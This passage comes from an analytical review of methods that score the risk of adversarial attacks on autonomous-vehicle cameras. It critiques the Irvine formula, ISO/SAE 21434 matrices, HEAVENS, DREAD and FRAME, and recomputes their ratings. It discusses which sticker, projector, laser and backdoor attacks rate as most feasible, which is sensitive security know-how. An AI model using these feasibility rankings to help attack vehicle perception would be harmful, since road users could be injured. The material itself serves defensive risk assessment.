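### Adding or multiplying

In a weighted sum, a high score on one factor can make up for a fatal weakness in another. Suppose a device always fools a car's camera but nobody can get it into position, so it scores 1 for effectiveness and 0 for ease. A poster works less reliably but is fairly easy to put up, so it scores 0.4 for effectiveness and 0.5 for ease. With equal weights, the device gets 0.50 and the poster 0.45, so the device ranks higher although it can never do harm. Multiplying the scores, as the Irvine formula does, gives the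 device 0 and the poster 0.20.

InvisPerturb scores 0 for economics but still scores slightly higher overall than AdvPatch, which costs almost nothing. Economics has a weight of only 0.1, so even the most expensive attack loses just a tenth of a point. With equal weights, AdvPatch ranks higher, with 0.61 to InvisPerturb's 0.54.

Multiplying scores has its own weakness, because an arbitrary choice of the lowest score on one scale can decide the ranking. InvisPerturb's zero for economics means that the attack is among the most expensive, not that it is impossible, since researchers have carried it out. If each score is raised to the power of its weight and the results are multiplied, InvisPerturb gets 0 and AdvPatch 0.54. But if the most expensive attacks scored 0.1 for economics instead of 0, InvisPerturb would get 0.57 and move back ahead.

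It makes sense to multiply the factors that an attack needs and add those that merely help. An attack that never works or that nobody can carry out should score zero whatever its other strengths, but ugliness alone should not reduce a score to zero. hiPAA treats both kinds of factor alike.

### Measuring stealth

Researchers disagree about how to measure even stealthiness, which looks like a single factor. Some ask people, as Wei and colleagues did. Others calculate the distance between the altered image and the original, usually with one of the norms that limit digital attacks. Guesmi and colleagues describe these norms as approximations of how people perceive a difference, but the approximations are poor.

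Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, measure stealth with nine indices because they consider no single one sufficient. Six compare an altered image with its original, two measure how natural or good the altered image looks on its own, and the ninth compares the statistics of whole sets of images. When they modified one standard digital attack to make it less visible, all the indices improved, but by very different amounts. One measure of perceptual difference fell by 31%, while a measure of structural similarity rose by only 3%. An assessor would have to choose weights to combine the indices into one stealth score, which is the same problem hiPAA has with its six parts.

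The result also depends on what the comparison holds constant. Researchers usually give every attack the same limit on pixel changes, often 16/255 of the brightness range. Dai and colleagues cite a benchmark of 23 attacks in which almost all were more visible at this limit than a basic one, projected gradient descent. But when they varied the limit from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at equal success rates, the stronger attacks were less visible on almost all the indices, because a stronger attack can reach a given success rate with smaller changes. The apparent trade-off between stealth and success came largely from the fixed limit.

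These indices were designed for digital images, but in a physical attack, people may notice a sticker on a sign and not suspect anything. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues point out that they may take it for decoration, urban art or vandalism. A sticker that looks like graffiti would score badly on any index that compares the sign with a clean one, but it might stay up for months. A user study could capture this only if it asked whether people would report the sticker, not just whether it looked odd.

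Ratings of still images also don't account for how long an attack is visible. SLAP's attack is "short-lived" (the "SL" in its name) because the attacker can switch the projector off. Wei and colleagues describe attacks with light as "highly stealthy" in general, but they give SLAP only 0.20 for stealthiness. A rating of 0.80 would raise its total from 0.71 to 0.83, the fourth-highest in their tables.

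### Success rates that do not share a scale

The Lancaster University review by Lopez Pellicer and colleagues lists its figures in two tables, one for digital attacks and one for physical attacks, but does not combine them into a score for each attack. The success rates given earlier, such as 65–85% for the fast gradient sign method, come from the digital table. The physical table gives "up to 91.49%" for stickers, up to 90% for flat patches, 57–74% for clothing and about 65% for billboards. For controlled lighting it gives a "fooling rate" of up to 93.7%, and for artificial raindrops an "accuracy drop" of 60–70%.

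The figures do not establish that stickers are a greater threat than billboards, because they may not be the same kind of value. According to the notes under the tables, the digital figures are extracted or averaged from benchmarks and attack papers, while the physical ones are maximum or typical values where a study reported several. Suppose a sticker succeeds in 91% of attempts at five metres, 60% at ten metres and 20% at twenty. Its maximum of 91% is higher than the billboards' 65%, but its average of 57% is lower.

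The percentages also measure different things. A billboard's misdetection rate is the share of cases in which the model failed, while an accuracy drop compares the model's accuracy with its accuracy before the attack. "A 60% drop" is also ambiguous, because a model that started at 90% accuracy ends up at 30% if the drop is in percentage points, but at 36% if it is relative.

The results are also harder to compare because the attacks work under different limits. In the digital table, a black-box method called Square Attack reaches 85–95%, more than the fast gradient sign method. But Square Attack may change each pixel by up to 0.05 of the brightness range, compared with 0.03 for the other method. The highest digital figure, 100%, belongs to backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model's training so that it fails whenever a chosen pattern appears. That figure covers only cases where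 the pattern is present and doesn't reflect how hard it is to tamper with the training.

Test conditions vary too. The billboard study used a 3D simulator, while others photographed printed objects. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that studies use incompatible sensors, attack models and test procedures, and that even small differences in where an attack is placed can change the result markedly. Wei and colleagues add that physical attacks are hard to repeat, because printers and materials differ and nobody can reproduce outdoor conditions exactly. Adjusting the published figures cannot correct for these differences, so an assessor would need someone to rerun the attacks under the same conditions to compare them.

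### What the model misses anyway

One adjustment is possible if researchers plan for it. Models also make mistakes when nobody attacks them, and a test that counts every mistake under attack gives the attack credit for these too. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, proposed subtracting them. Their score for a patch P is

S(P, E) = (1/|E|) × Σ (f₀,ₑ − f_P,ₑ) / n.

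Here E is the set of test conditions and |E| is their number. For each condition e, f₀,ₑ is the number of detections without the patch, f_P,ₑ is the number with it, and n is the number of frames. A patch scores 1 if the model always finds the object without it and never with it. A negative score means the patch helped the model detect the object.

They tested three optimised patches and a blank white square, each meant to hide a green vase from the object detector YOLOv2. They used 500 frames for each of 20 combinations of distance, lighting and position. Without any patch, the detector missed the vase in 22% of frames on average. In one set-up, with the vase very close and under an LED bulb, it missed the vase in all 500 frames without a patch but found it in all 500 with the white square in view.

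With the best patch in place, the detector missed the vase in 76% of frames, so the patch's corrected score is 0.54. The blank white square scored 0.24, higher than the weakest optimised patch, which scored 0.14. The square controls for the effect of blocking the view, so the optimised pattern accounts for about 0.30 of the best patch's 0.54.

The correction subtracts the same 22 percentage points from every patch, so it does not change the ranking within this experiment. It matters when researchers compare experiments in which the models had different baseline error rates. hiPAA's effectiveness formula also corrects for baseline performance, but it divides where Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero subtract. Applied to the same frames, it would give the best patch 0.69 instead of 0.54.

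Their evidence is limited to one vase and one detector. They found no patch whose score differed significantly from 0, even with 10,000 frames per patch. Five hundred frames of a motionless scene are nearly identical, so they provide little more evidence than one. The same caution applies to any success rate calculated over the frames of a video.

### From attacks to consequences

Even a perfectly comparable success rate would not measure how much harm an attack does, and hiPAA has no component for harm. The Lancaster review addresses this with its Exposure–Impact Matrix, a diagram that links weaknesses in AI systems to types of attack and their consequences. For example, models' sensitivity to small input changes allows adversarial examples, which can lead to crashes and casualties. Because models resemble one another, an attack designed for one may work on many and spread the damage across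 several makes of vehicle. The matrix also links the need for large training datasets to data poisoning, and access to a model's outputs to the theft of its design.

The matrix can help a manufacturer check that it has not overlooked a type of attack. The review gives numerical scores to defences, but the matrix contains no numbers. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues support the matrix with eight studies but describe several of the consequences only as possibilities, such as "potential crashes".

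Elsewhere in the review they distinguish between misreading an object and failing to detect it, which bears on severity. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a 45 mph sign still detects a sign and can follow the road, but it makes the wrong decision. If a pedestrian's patterned T-shirt hides them from the detector, the car does not register that anyone is there. In the matrix, both attacks follow the same path from sensitive inputs to crashes and casualties, as would a sticker that only makes a car brake for no reason on an empty road.

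## The car industry's risk matrix applied to camera attacks

ISO/SAE 21434 is the car industry's cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, published in August 2021. Its procedure for threat analysis and risk assessment grades harm and produces a risk value from 1 to 5. A sticker that hides a pedestrian should get a higher impact rating than one that makes a car brake on an empty road, even if both are equally easy to put up.

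### From damage scenario to risk value

Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, summarise the procedure. Assessors first define the item they are assessing, including its boundary, its functions and any assumptions about its security. Six activities follow. For a camera system that reads traffic signs, they might go like this:

1. Identify assets and damage scenarios. The asset is the label the system gives each sign. If someone can corrupt that label, the car may run a stop sign and hit another vehicle, and this collision is the damage scenario.
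2. Identify threat scenarios, the possible causes of the damage. Here, someone alters a stop sign so that the model reads it as a speed limit.
3. Rate the impact. Assessors grade the damage as severe, major, moderate or negligible in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. A fatal collision would be severe for safety and negligible for privacy.
4. Analyse the attack paths, meaning the ways to bring the threat about. One path uses a sticker and another a projector.
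5. Rate the feasibility of each path as high, medium, low or very low. The less effort a path takes, the higher its rating.
6. Determine the risk value from impact and feasibility. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the most feasible one counts.

The manufacturer then decides whether to reduce the risk or accept it.

The standard prescribes these steps but leaves much of the grading to the assessors. They can rate feasibility by adding up points for the effort an attack takes, by the attacker's distance from the target, or with a formula from CVSS, a general scoring system for software vulnerabilities. They may also design their own formula or matrix for the risk value.

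UN Regulation 155 makes this kind of assessment a legal requirement. Manufacturers must run a cybersecurity management system, an organised process for finding, assessing, reducing and monitoring risks from a vehicle's design to the end of its life. According to onsemi (2023), a chip maker that sells image sensors, the regulation has been binding since July 2022, and manufacturers cannot satisfy it just by using parts that comply with ISO/SAE 21434. The trade article *Automotive Imaging Systems* notes that the regulation's examples of vulnerabilities include manipulated electronic hardware, and that manufacturers must also protect camera images against unauthorised access.

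### Points for effort

Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the standard to published attacks on cameras. They follow an image through four layers: the physical world in front of the camera, the sensor and lens, the data preparation that turns raw readings into a picture, and the applications that interpret it. They rate an attack's feasibility by adding up points for four factors, and a higher total means a harder attack.

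| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Black-box 0, grey-box 5, white-box 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Under 100 m 0, under 10 m 1, under 1 m 4, under 0.1 m 10, remote 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low and 25–38 very low. Kühr and colleagues left out the points method's fifth factor, elapsed time, because most of the attacks exploit hardware characteristics, which they think distorts the factor's meaning.

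They graded impact only on safety and operation. An attack is severe if it can cause life-threatening or fatal injuries or the loss of a core vehicle function, and moderate if it can cause light or moderate injuries or partly degrade a function. They added their own criterion, which rates an attack higher if the attacker can choose which wrong output it produces. They give no formula for combining the three grades into one.

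The risk value comes from this matrix:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The matrix is a multiplication in disguise. If the grades for impact (I) and feasibility (F) each run from 1 to 4, every cell follows from

R = max(1, round(5 × I × F / 16)).

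The paper's printed formula rounds before multiplying by 5, which would allow only the values 1 and 5, but the matrix itself is consistent. Krisper's objection to multiplying ordinal grades applies here too. A severe attack with very low feasibility gets 5 × 4 × 1 / 16 = 1.25, which rounds to 1, the same value as a harmless attack.

### The ratings of 38 attacks

Kühr and colleagues classify risk values of 1 and 2 as low, 3 as medium, and 4 and 5 as high. Their text refers to 35 attack papers, but their table of results lists 38.

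| Layer | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Sensor | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Data preparation | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Application | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All layers | 13 | 12 | 13 |

Kühr and colleagues looked for attacks that exploit the way a camera works and left general physical adversarial examples to other surveys, so the even split does not mean that a third of all camera attacks are dangerous.

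Four attacks have the top value of 5, and all use light. Two project images onto objects, one aims a laser at traffic lights, and one blinds the camera with infrared light. Such attacks were at the bottom of the Irvine ranking, but in the camera study specialised equipment adds only 4 points, and being noticed adds none.

Three attacks from the study show how the points add up. The first displays an image on a screen and can adapt it to the scene, the second projects an image onto an object, and the third uses a printed overlay or stickers.

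| | Display | Projector | Sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | White-box (11) | Black-box (0) | White-box (11) |
| Equipment | Multiple bespoke (9) | Specialised (4) | Standard (0) |
| Tested distance | Under 100 m (0) | Under 10 m (1) | Under 10 m (1) |
| Expertise | Multiple experts (8) | Expert (6) | Multiple experts (8) |
| Total | 28 | 11 | 20 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High | Low |
| Impact | Severe or major | Severe | Major |
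| Risk value | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Several attacks with severe or major impact, like the display, have a low risk value, mainly because they require white-box knowledge. That knowledge adds 11 points, and a highly feasible attack can have at most 13. Specialised equipment brings the total to 15 before expertise or distance is counted, so an attack that needs both can reach medium feasibility at best. In the physical-world layer, all six low-risk attacks are white-box and all five high-risk attacks are black-box.

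Kühr and colleagues graded the knowledge each attack requires according to the threat model in its original paper, which may differ from what an attacker really needs. For example, two of the attacks blind a camera with light, using standard equipment at under ten metres, but one has a risk value of 4 and the other a 2. The second is rated lower partly because its impact is lower and partly because it is graded white-box, although shining a bright light into a lens would not normally require the model's parameters. If it were graded black-box, it would get a 3.

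### Small changes near a boundary

The sticker's total of 20 is the minimum for a low feasibility rating. If one expert could design the sticker instead of several, the total would be 18, feasibility would be medium and the risk value would rise from 2 to 3. The standard doesn't specify how to decide whether the work takes one expert or several.

The largest jump in risk value is in the top row of the matrix, which has no 2. A severe attack has a risk value of 3 at 24 points and 1 at 25 points, but a further increase to 38 points doesn't change the value.

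A more careful assessment might settle some borderline cases, but it costs money. Vielberth (2024) notes that assessments become more detailed as security experts spend more time on them, and that manufacturers have little guidance on how much is enough. Two teams with different budgets could therefore put the same attack on different sides of a boundary.

Leaving out elapsed time can change the ratings much more. In the version of the points method that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, time adds 0 points for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 4 for up to a month, 10 for up to six months and 19 for anything longer. The highest possible total is 57, compared with 38 for Kühr and colleagues. They kept the same boundaries, so attacks that took a long time to develop look easier than under the full method.

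The projector attack scores 11 points when time is left out. If an attacker needed a week to find the weakness and carry out the attack, the score would rise to 12 and the risk value would stay at 5. The risk value would fall to 4 if this took a month, 3 if it took six months, and 1 if it took longer. Time may matter less once researchers have published a method, because later attackers can skip much of the work. But expertise may also matter less then, and Kühr and colleagues did count it.

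### What a tested distance measures

In the standard, the window of opportunity describes the attacker's access to the target, including how long it lasts. Kühr and colleagues replaced this with the distance at which the original researchers tested the attack. Distance is easy to look up, and an attack from across the street is plausibly easier to carry out than one that requires touching the lens.

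However, the tested distance also depends on the size of the laboratory. An attack tested only at 90 centimetres gets 4 points, even if it would work at 20 metres. For the display, the distance came from a simulation. The figure also leaves out time. A car at 50 km/h covers ten metres in about 0.7 seconds, so a projector that works only within ten metres has to fool the car in that time, unless the car is already slowing down.

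Remote attacks get 10 points, the same as attacks that work only within ten centimetres. Kühr and colleagues reason that a remote attacker would first have to break into the vehicle's software. The standard's distance-based method instead treats attacks as more feasible the more remote they are. For an attacker who already controls a maker's software updates, as in Lopez Pellicer and colleagues' example, the remote attack may well be easier.

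The camera used in the test matters too. The projector attack was tested with a Canon EOS Rebel T6i, a camera for photographers. Kühr and colleagues give this attack their highest risk value, even though they criticise earlier work for using smartphones and semi-professional cameras instead of automotive hardware.

Their own experiment shows how much a camera setting can affect whether an attack works. They placed a stop sign ten metres from a test camera and aimed a commercial rangefinder's laser into the lens from just below the sign. An object detector found the sign with a confidence score of 0.9996 when the laser was off, but missed it when the laser was on. When they switched on the camera's high dynamic range mode, which records very bright and very dark areas in one image, the detector found the sign again with a score of 0.99, although it still mistook a building for a train.

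Automotive image sensors commonly have this mode, so a blinding attack with a risk value of 4 may deserve a lower one on many cars. A test of a single scene with one laser can't show how many. A manufacturer could run the same test on its own camera before rating the attack. The standard is meant to be applied this way, to a defined item, but Kühr and colleagues had to rate attacks on whatever equipment the papers used.

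### Is white-box knowledge a real barrier?

An attacker who can use a substitute model, as in the Proofpoint case, may not need to know the target's internals. If this works for the sticker, knowledge of the target adds nothing to the total, which falls from 20 to 9. Feasibility becomes high and the risk value rises from 2 to 4. If the attacker needs partial knowledge, the total is 14 and the risk value is 3.

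The objection is stronger under the standard's own rule, which rates a threat scenario by its most feasible path. One workable transfer attack is enough to raise the rating, however difficult the white-box version is. Kühr and colleagues rated each paper separately, so a low value for one sticker attack does not mean that the threat of a misread sign is low. Someone who copies a finished design may need even less knowledge and expertise than its inventor. If copying required no special knowledge or expertise, the sticker would have a total of 1.

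An attack may fail more often when transferred to a new model. The points don't account for this, because attack success rate is not one of the four factors. Replacing a white-box attack with a transferred one therefore removes 11 points and adds none for any extra failures.

The camera can also stop an attack from transferring. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) designed an attack that fooled a classifier through one camera's optics and image processing but did not fool the same classifier through other cameras. They confirmed this with automotive hardware. The result shows that an attacker who knows the model may also need to know the camera. Because they designed the attack to be selective, it does not show how often an ordinary sticker fails on a different camera.

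A more recent assessment under the same standard rated stickers differently. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) considered a sticker that is placed on a vehicle and makes a model see an empty road. They rated its impact high because it could cause a crash, its feasibility medium because the attacker has to get close, and its risk high. They did not mention knowledge of the model when explaining the feasibility rating. If Kühr and colleagues had ignored knowledge too, their sticker would also have been rated high risk, with a value of 4.

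Failing to see a vehicle may be worse than misreading a sign, but impact can't account for the whole difference between the ratings, because even a severe impact would only raise the camera study's sticker to 3. Until someone measures how well a sticker transfers to the car in question, the matrix supports any value from 2 to 4.

### HEAVENS: weights before the matrix

Kühr and colleagues do not explain how they combined their impact grades, but HEAVENS, another method for automotive risk assessment, has a formula for this. As Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe it, each of the four impact categories gets a value of 0, 1, 10 or 100. Safety and financial damage have a weight of 10, and operational damage and privacy a weight of 1. The overall impact is

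I = Σ wᵢIᵢ / (100 × Σ wᵢ),

where Iᵢ is the value for a category and wᵢ its weight. An impact below 0.01 is negligible, from 0.01 moderate, from 0.05 major and from 0.45 severe.

In the example, an attacker sends false speed-limit messages to slow down other cars. The attack scores 1 for safety, 10 for financial damage, 100 for operation and 0 for privacy. The result is (10 × 1 + 10 × 10 + 1 × 100) / 2,200 = 0.095, which is rated a major impact.

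The steps of ten keep a minor nuisance from outweighing a death, which is an improvement on adding grades from 1 to 4. But the boundaries can still produce odd results. A fatal crash with no other damage scores 1,000 / 2,200 = 0.4545, just enough to be severe. A crash with severe but survivable injuries and no other damage scores 0.045 and is moderate. If assessors add a category, such as breaches of regulations, with a weight of 1 and a value of 0, the fatal crash scores 1,000 / 2,300 = 0.435 and is only major, although Abouelnaga and Jakobs consider it an advantage that categories can be added without changing the boundaries.

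HEAVENS rates feasibility on the same four factors as the camera study. It also leaves out elapsed time, in its case on the grounds that time is proportional to the other four. HEAVENS gives each factor 0 to 3 points, with 3 for the easiest, and divides the sum by the maximum possible. Feasibility is very low below 0.30, low from 0.30, medium from 0.60 and high from 0.80.

The projector would score 3 for knowledge, 2 for equipment, 1 for expertise and, if "under 10 m" counts as a large window of opportunity, 2 for the window. Its total would be 8/12 = 0.67, which lowers its feasibility from high to medium. The sticker would score 0 for knowledge, 3 for equipment, 0 for expertise and 2 for the window. Its total would be 5/12 = 0.42, so its feasibility stays low.

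However, the two methods use different matrices. For a major impact with low feasibility, HEAVENS gives a risk value of 3, while the camera study gives 2. With the same grades for impact and feasibility, the sticker would be a medium risk under HEAVENS instead of a low one. For a major impact with high feasibility, HEAVENS gives 5 and the camera study gives 4. ISO/SAE 21434 allows both matrices, so a risk value is hard to interpret without knowing which matrix was used.

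EVITA, an older method that HEAVENS builds on, gives each category its own risk level, so the categories don't have to be weighed against each other. It also rates harm higher if several vehicles are affected, which would matter for a poster that a thousand cars pass in a day. The safety risk level also depends on whether the driver could still prevent an accident. This factor can't lower the risk level for a car without a driver to take over.

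### DREAD: an average of five grades

In *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology*, Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues (2025) scored 42 threats with DREAD instead of a matrix. DREAD is a software security scheme named after its five factors: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In their table, each factor gets a grade of up to 4, and the score is the average. The entry "adversarial visual input", whose example is a stop sign that a detector mistakes for a speed sign, scores (3 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 5 = 3.8.

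This is the highest score in the table, shared with five other threats, including false GPS signals and a breach of cloud data. Hijacking the brakes scores 3.4. Its damage grade is higher, 4 compared with 3, but it gets only 2 for discoverability because the weakness is harder to find. Damage makes up a fifth of the score, so a threat can rank above a more harmful one simply because it is easier to discover. In the camera study's matrix, by contrast, an attack with negligible impact cannot score above 1.

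The grades are hard to check because Wong Paz and colleagues give no criteria for them. Some of the averages are also wrong. Two threats have the same five grades but scores of 2.5 and 2.4. The grades for an attack on the car's modem average 3.2, but its listed score is 2.6.

Another entry in the table, "tampering with the environment", also covers printed images. It gets 4 for damage, reproducibility and discoverability but 1 for exploitability and affected users, for an average of 2.8. Adversarial visual input gets 4 for both of those last two. A printed picture that fools a car's camera could go under either entry, and classing it as tampering would move it from joint first place to the bottom third of the table.

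## General risk scores for attacks on machine learning

Assessors assign the grades in a DREAD table or a carmaker's risk matrix, and they need to know how attacks on machine learning work. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) is meant to remove that need. The owner only has to answer questions about the system, which could be anything from an email filter to a satellite. FRAME then scores each type of attack from 0 to 10, using success rates from published papers. It rates the digital and physical versions of an attack separately before combining them, so in principle it could compare the pixel attack with the poster.

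### From a questionnaire to a score

The owner first picks a threat actor, such as an employee or a customer, and answers 33 questions. Eleven are about harm, for example how severe it would be if an attacker caused wrong outputs for chosen inputs. Eighteen are about how exposed the system is, and four are about the model and its task, data and field. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system. Each answer about harm or exposure becomes a number between 0 and 1.

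FRAME has a fixed list of attack types, each with its own feasibility factors. Five of the types use adversarial examples, and they differ in what the attacker knows or can observe. The score for an attack takes five steps, where m stands for the mode, digital or physical:

1. **Feasibility.** F_m = Score(m) × ∏ Score(f). Score(m) is how easily the attacker can reach the model's input in that mode, and the product covers the attack's other factors.
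2. **Scaling.** N_m = (log(F_m + ε) − min) / (max − min). The minimum and maximum run over all attacks in that mode, so the hardest attack gets 0 and the easiest gets 1. The small number ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero.
3. **Likelihood in each mode.** L_m = N_m × SR_m, where SR_m is the success rate from the literature.
4. **Overall likelihood.** L = 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical).
5. **Score.** S = 10 × L × I, where I is the impact, with a maximum of 10.

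Suppose someone has designed a pattern that hides a stop sign. Inserting it into the car's image data is hard, so its scaled digital feasibility is 0.2, but it works there 90% of the time. As a sticker it has a feasibility of 0.8 and works 40% of the time. With an impact of 0.7, the calculation is

- digital: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- physical: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- overall: 1 − 0.82 × 0.68 = 0.442
- score: 10 × 0.442 × 0.7 = 3.1.

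The sticker contributes more than the digital version, although its success rate is less than half as high.

FRAME also handles the attacker's knowledge better than the camera study's points method does. A white-box attack scores zero if the attacker lacks full knowledge of the model or full access to its workings. An attack designed on a substitute model is a separate entry with its own success rate, so the score can reflect how often such attacks fail on the real target.

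### An impact formula that runs backwards

Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with the number and severity of the harms an attack causes. Their printed formula is

I = ∏ (1 − Score(i)),

where Score(i) is the severity of harm i. This falls as severity rises. A single harm with a severity of 0.7 gives an impact of 0.3, which would lower the score in the example from 3.1 to 1.3. A harm with the maximum severity of 1 would give a score of zero.

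The complement, 1 − ∏ (1 − Score(i)), matches the text's description, and Shapira and colleagues probably used it. Their top-ranked attack on an email filter scores 7.48. Because the likelihood can't exceed 1, the impact must be at least 0.748. FRAME links this attack to only one harm, so under the printed formula the severity could be no more than 0.252. But the filter's owners stressed that the attack would be severe. The same attack scores 5.984 on two other systems, exactly 0.8 times as much, which would fit the complement if the five possible answers on severity counted as 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

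The mistake is therefore probably only in the printed formula, but anyone who programs FRAME from the paper would rank the most harmful attacks last. In late August 2025, the preprint's public record listed only the original version.

The complement can count the same damage more than once. Three harms with a severity of 0.5 combine to 0.875, more than one harm of 0.8, even if the three describe the same damage. The opposite problem, giving different harms the same score, is more serious for a car. All five types of adversarial example share one question about severity, so an attack that hides a pedestrian gets the same impact score as one that makes the car brake for no reason.

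Shapira and colleagues suggest a separate questionnaire for each model when a system has several. This would help if different models handled signs and pedestrians, but often one detector finds both. Shapira and colleagues would then merge the results into one list, which wouldn't show whether the LiDAR detects what the camera misses.

### Scores that depend on the other attacks

Step 2 makes an attack's feasibility depend on which other attacks are listed. Suppose a poster, the easiest attack in its mode, has a raw feasibility of 0.4 and a sticker has 0.1. The sticker's scaled feasibility depends on the hardest attack.

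| Hardest attack in the mode | Its raw feasibility | Sticker's scaled feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| The sticker itself | 0.1 | 0 |
| A harder attack | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| A much harder attack | 0.0001 | 0.83 |

The sticker is the same in every row. Owners would not normally edit FRAME's list, but their answers determine the raw values. If a company protects its training data better, attacks that tamper with training become harder. If one of these was already the hardest attack on the list, the minimum falls and the sticker, an unrelated attack, gets a higher risk score.

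The answer to the question about physical access multiplies the raw feasibility of every attack that has to be triggered physically, but the scaling can cancel its effect. If the answer drops from 1 to 0.2, raw values of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.01 become 0.08, 0.02 and 0.002, while the scaled values stay at 1, 0.62 and 0. A car in city traffic and one in a fenced depot would therefore get the same physical feasibility, apart from a small effect of ε.

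The answer would matter if the comparison also included attacks that need no trigger, such as some forms of data poisoning. Without them, an attack would have the same position in both modes as long as both lists were the same, and could not have feasibilities of 0.2 and 0.8 as in the example. This is a serious fault in a scheme meant to separate digital from physical attacks, but a fixed minimum and maximum would correct it.

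The choice of ε also matters if the hardest attack has a feasibility of zero. In that case, the sticker's scaled feasibility is 0.77 when ε is 0.001 and 0.89 when ε is 0.000001. Shapira and colleagues say only that ε is small.

Like the Irvine formula, the raw product wrongly multiplies grades as if they were independent probabilities. Scaling moves the result even further from a probability. The poster's feasibility is four times the sticker's before scaling but only 1.6 times the sticker's afterward.

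### Two modes, one model

Step 4 is the standard formula for the chance that at least one of two independent events happens. But the digital and physical versions of an attack target the same model, and often the same weakness in it. If one version works only in cases where the other would also work, their successes are not independent.

In the example, the overall likelihood is 0.442 if the attack's success in one mode is independent of its success in the other. If the successes overlap as much as possible, the likelihood is 0.32, the larger of the two modes' values, and the score falls to 2.2. If the attack never succeeds in both modes in the same case, the likelihood is 0.50 and the score is 3.5. A shared weakness makes the lower end of this range more plausible, so FRAME probably overrates attacks that work in both modes.

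The formula also assumes that the attacker tries both modes. Someone who puts stickers on signs usually can't access a car's image data, and someone who can access it may not bother with stickers. For an attacker who will use only one mode, the larger of the two likelihoods would be a better estimate than the combination.

### Success rates read by a language model

FRAME's success rates come from a dataset that Shapira and colleagues built from papers published since 2010 in selected journals and conferences. They used GPT-4o to extract the attacks, test conditions and success rates from each paper. When records match both the attack and the owner's system, FRAME uses only those. Otherwise, it relaxes the criteria step by step and takes a weighted average in which closer matches count more. For example, if the closest group averages 40% with a weight of 3, and a broader group averages 80%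 with a weight of 1, the estimate is 50%.

The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. That average doesn't show how many errors were in the success rates, where they matter most. If the language model had confused the digital result with the physical one and recorded the sticker's success rate as 90%, the example's score would have risen from 3.1 to 5.4.

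Even a correct record may be hard to use, because averaging published success rates doesn't put them on the same scale. There are also far fewer records of physical attacks. Shapira and colleagues single out speech recognition as a field where physical attacks are notable, and they make up 14.5% of the records there.

Some of the published scores suggest that the matching is loose. The email filter and a model that ranks product photographs both get exactly 7.48 for the same attack, although their inputs are different. FRAME may have fallen back on the same broad set of records for both. If so, an estimate for a car's camera might also draw on attacks that have little to do with driving.

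The dataset also supplies the figures for testing adversarial retraining, a defence which trains a model again on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. Shapira and colleagues multiply an attack's old score by its success rate after retraining, so a score of 6.0 and a success rate of 30% give 1.8. But the old score already includes the success rate before retraining, so if an attack succeeded 40% of the time and retraining changed nothing, its score would still fall by 60%. Multiplying by the ratio of the new rate to the old one would avoid this.

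### The validation on six systems

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six deployed systems. None was a vehicle, and the top-ranked attacks all arrived as data, such as emails, uploaded images or network traffic. The part of FRAME that matters most for road signs therefore went largely untested.

| System | Highest-ranked attack | Its score | Experts' rating of FRAME's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
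| Scoring of product reviews | Adversarial examples refined by trial and error | 5.984 | 9/10 |
| Email filter for malware | The same | 7.48 | 9/10 |
| Traffic control in a mobile network | A hidden trigger planted through training data | 7.0 | 10/10 |
| Ranking of product photographs | Adversarial examples refined by trial and error | 7.48 | 8/10 |
| Control of a satellite's beams | The same | 7.389 | 10/10 |
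| Relevance of products to a search | The same | 5.984 | 8/10 |

People who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire and then reviewed FRAME's top threats. They generally agreed with them, though the owners of the photograph model endorsed only the first three of the five listed for it. Three experts on attacks against machine learning then discussed and jointly assessed each case. On average, they rated the accuracy of the individual attack scores 9.2 out of 10 and the attacks' relevance 8.9. They gave their lowest marks to the fifth-ranked attack on the product search model, an attempt to reconstruct its training data, which got 2 for relevance.

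These ratings are weak evidence because the experts saw FRAME's ranking before judging it. A plausible list is easy to agree with, and they might have agreed with a different one too. If they had ranked the attacks themselves without seeing FRAME's output, the two rankings could have been compared. The three experts also gave one collective answer per question, so the results don't show how much experts differ. Nobody carried out the attacks to see whether those with high scores succeeded more often.

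FRAME already considers what feedback an attacker gets, but the experts suggested also asking how many queries an attack needs. This matters for driving because a car's camera is much harder to query than an email filter.

Not all general methods produce a single score. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values from ranges for likelihood and impact to produce a distribution of possible losses. In the stop-sign example, a physical success rate between 20% and 90% would give FRAME scores from 2.2 to 5.4, a range that is more informative than 3.1 alone.

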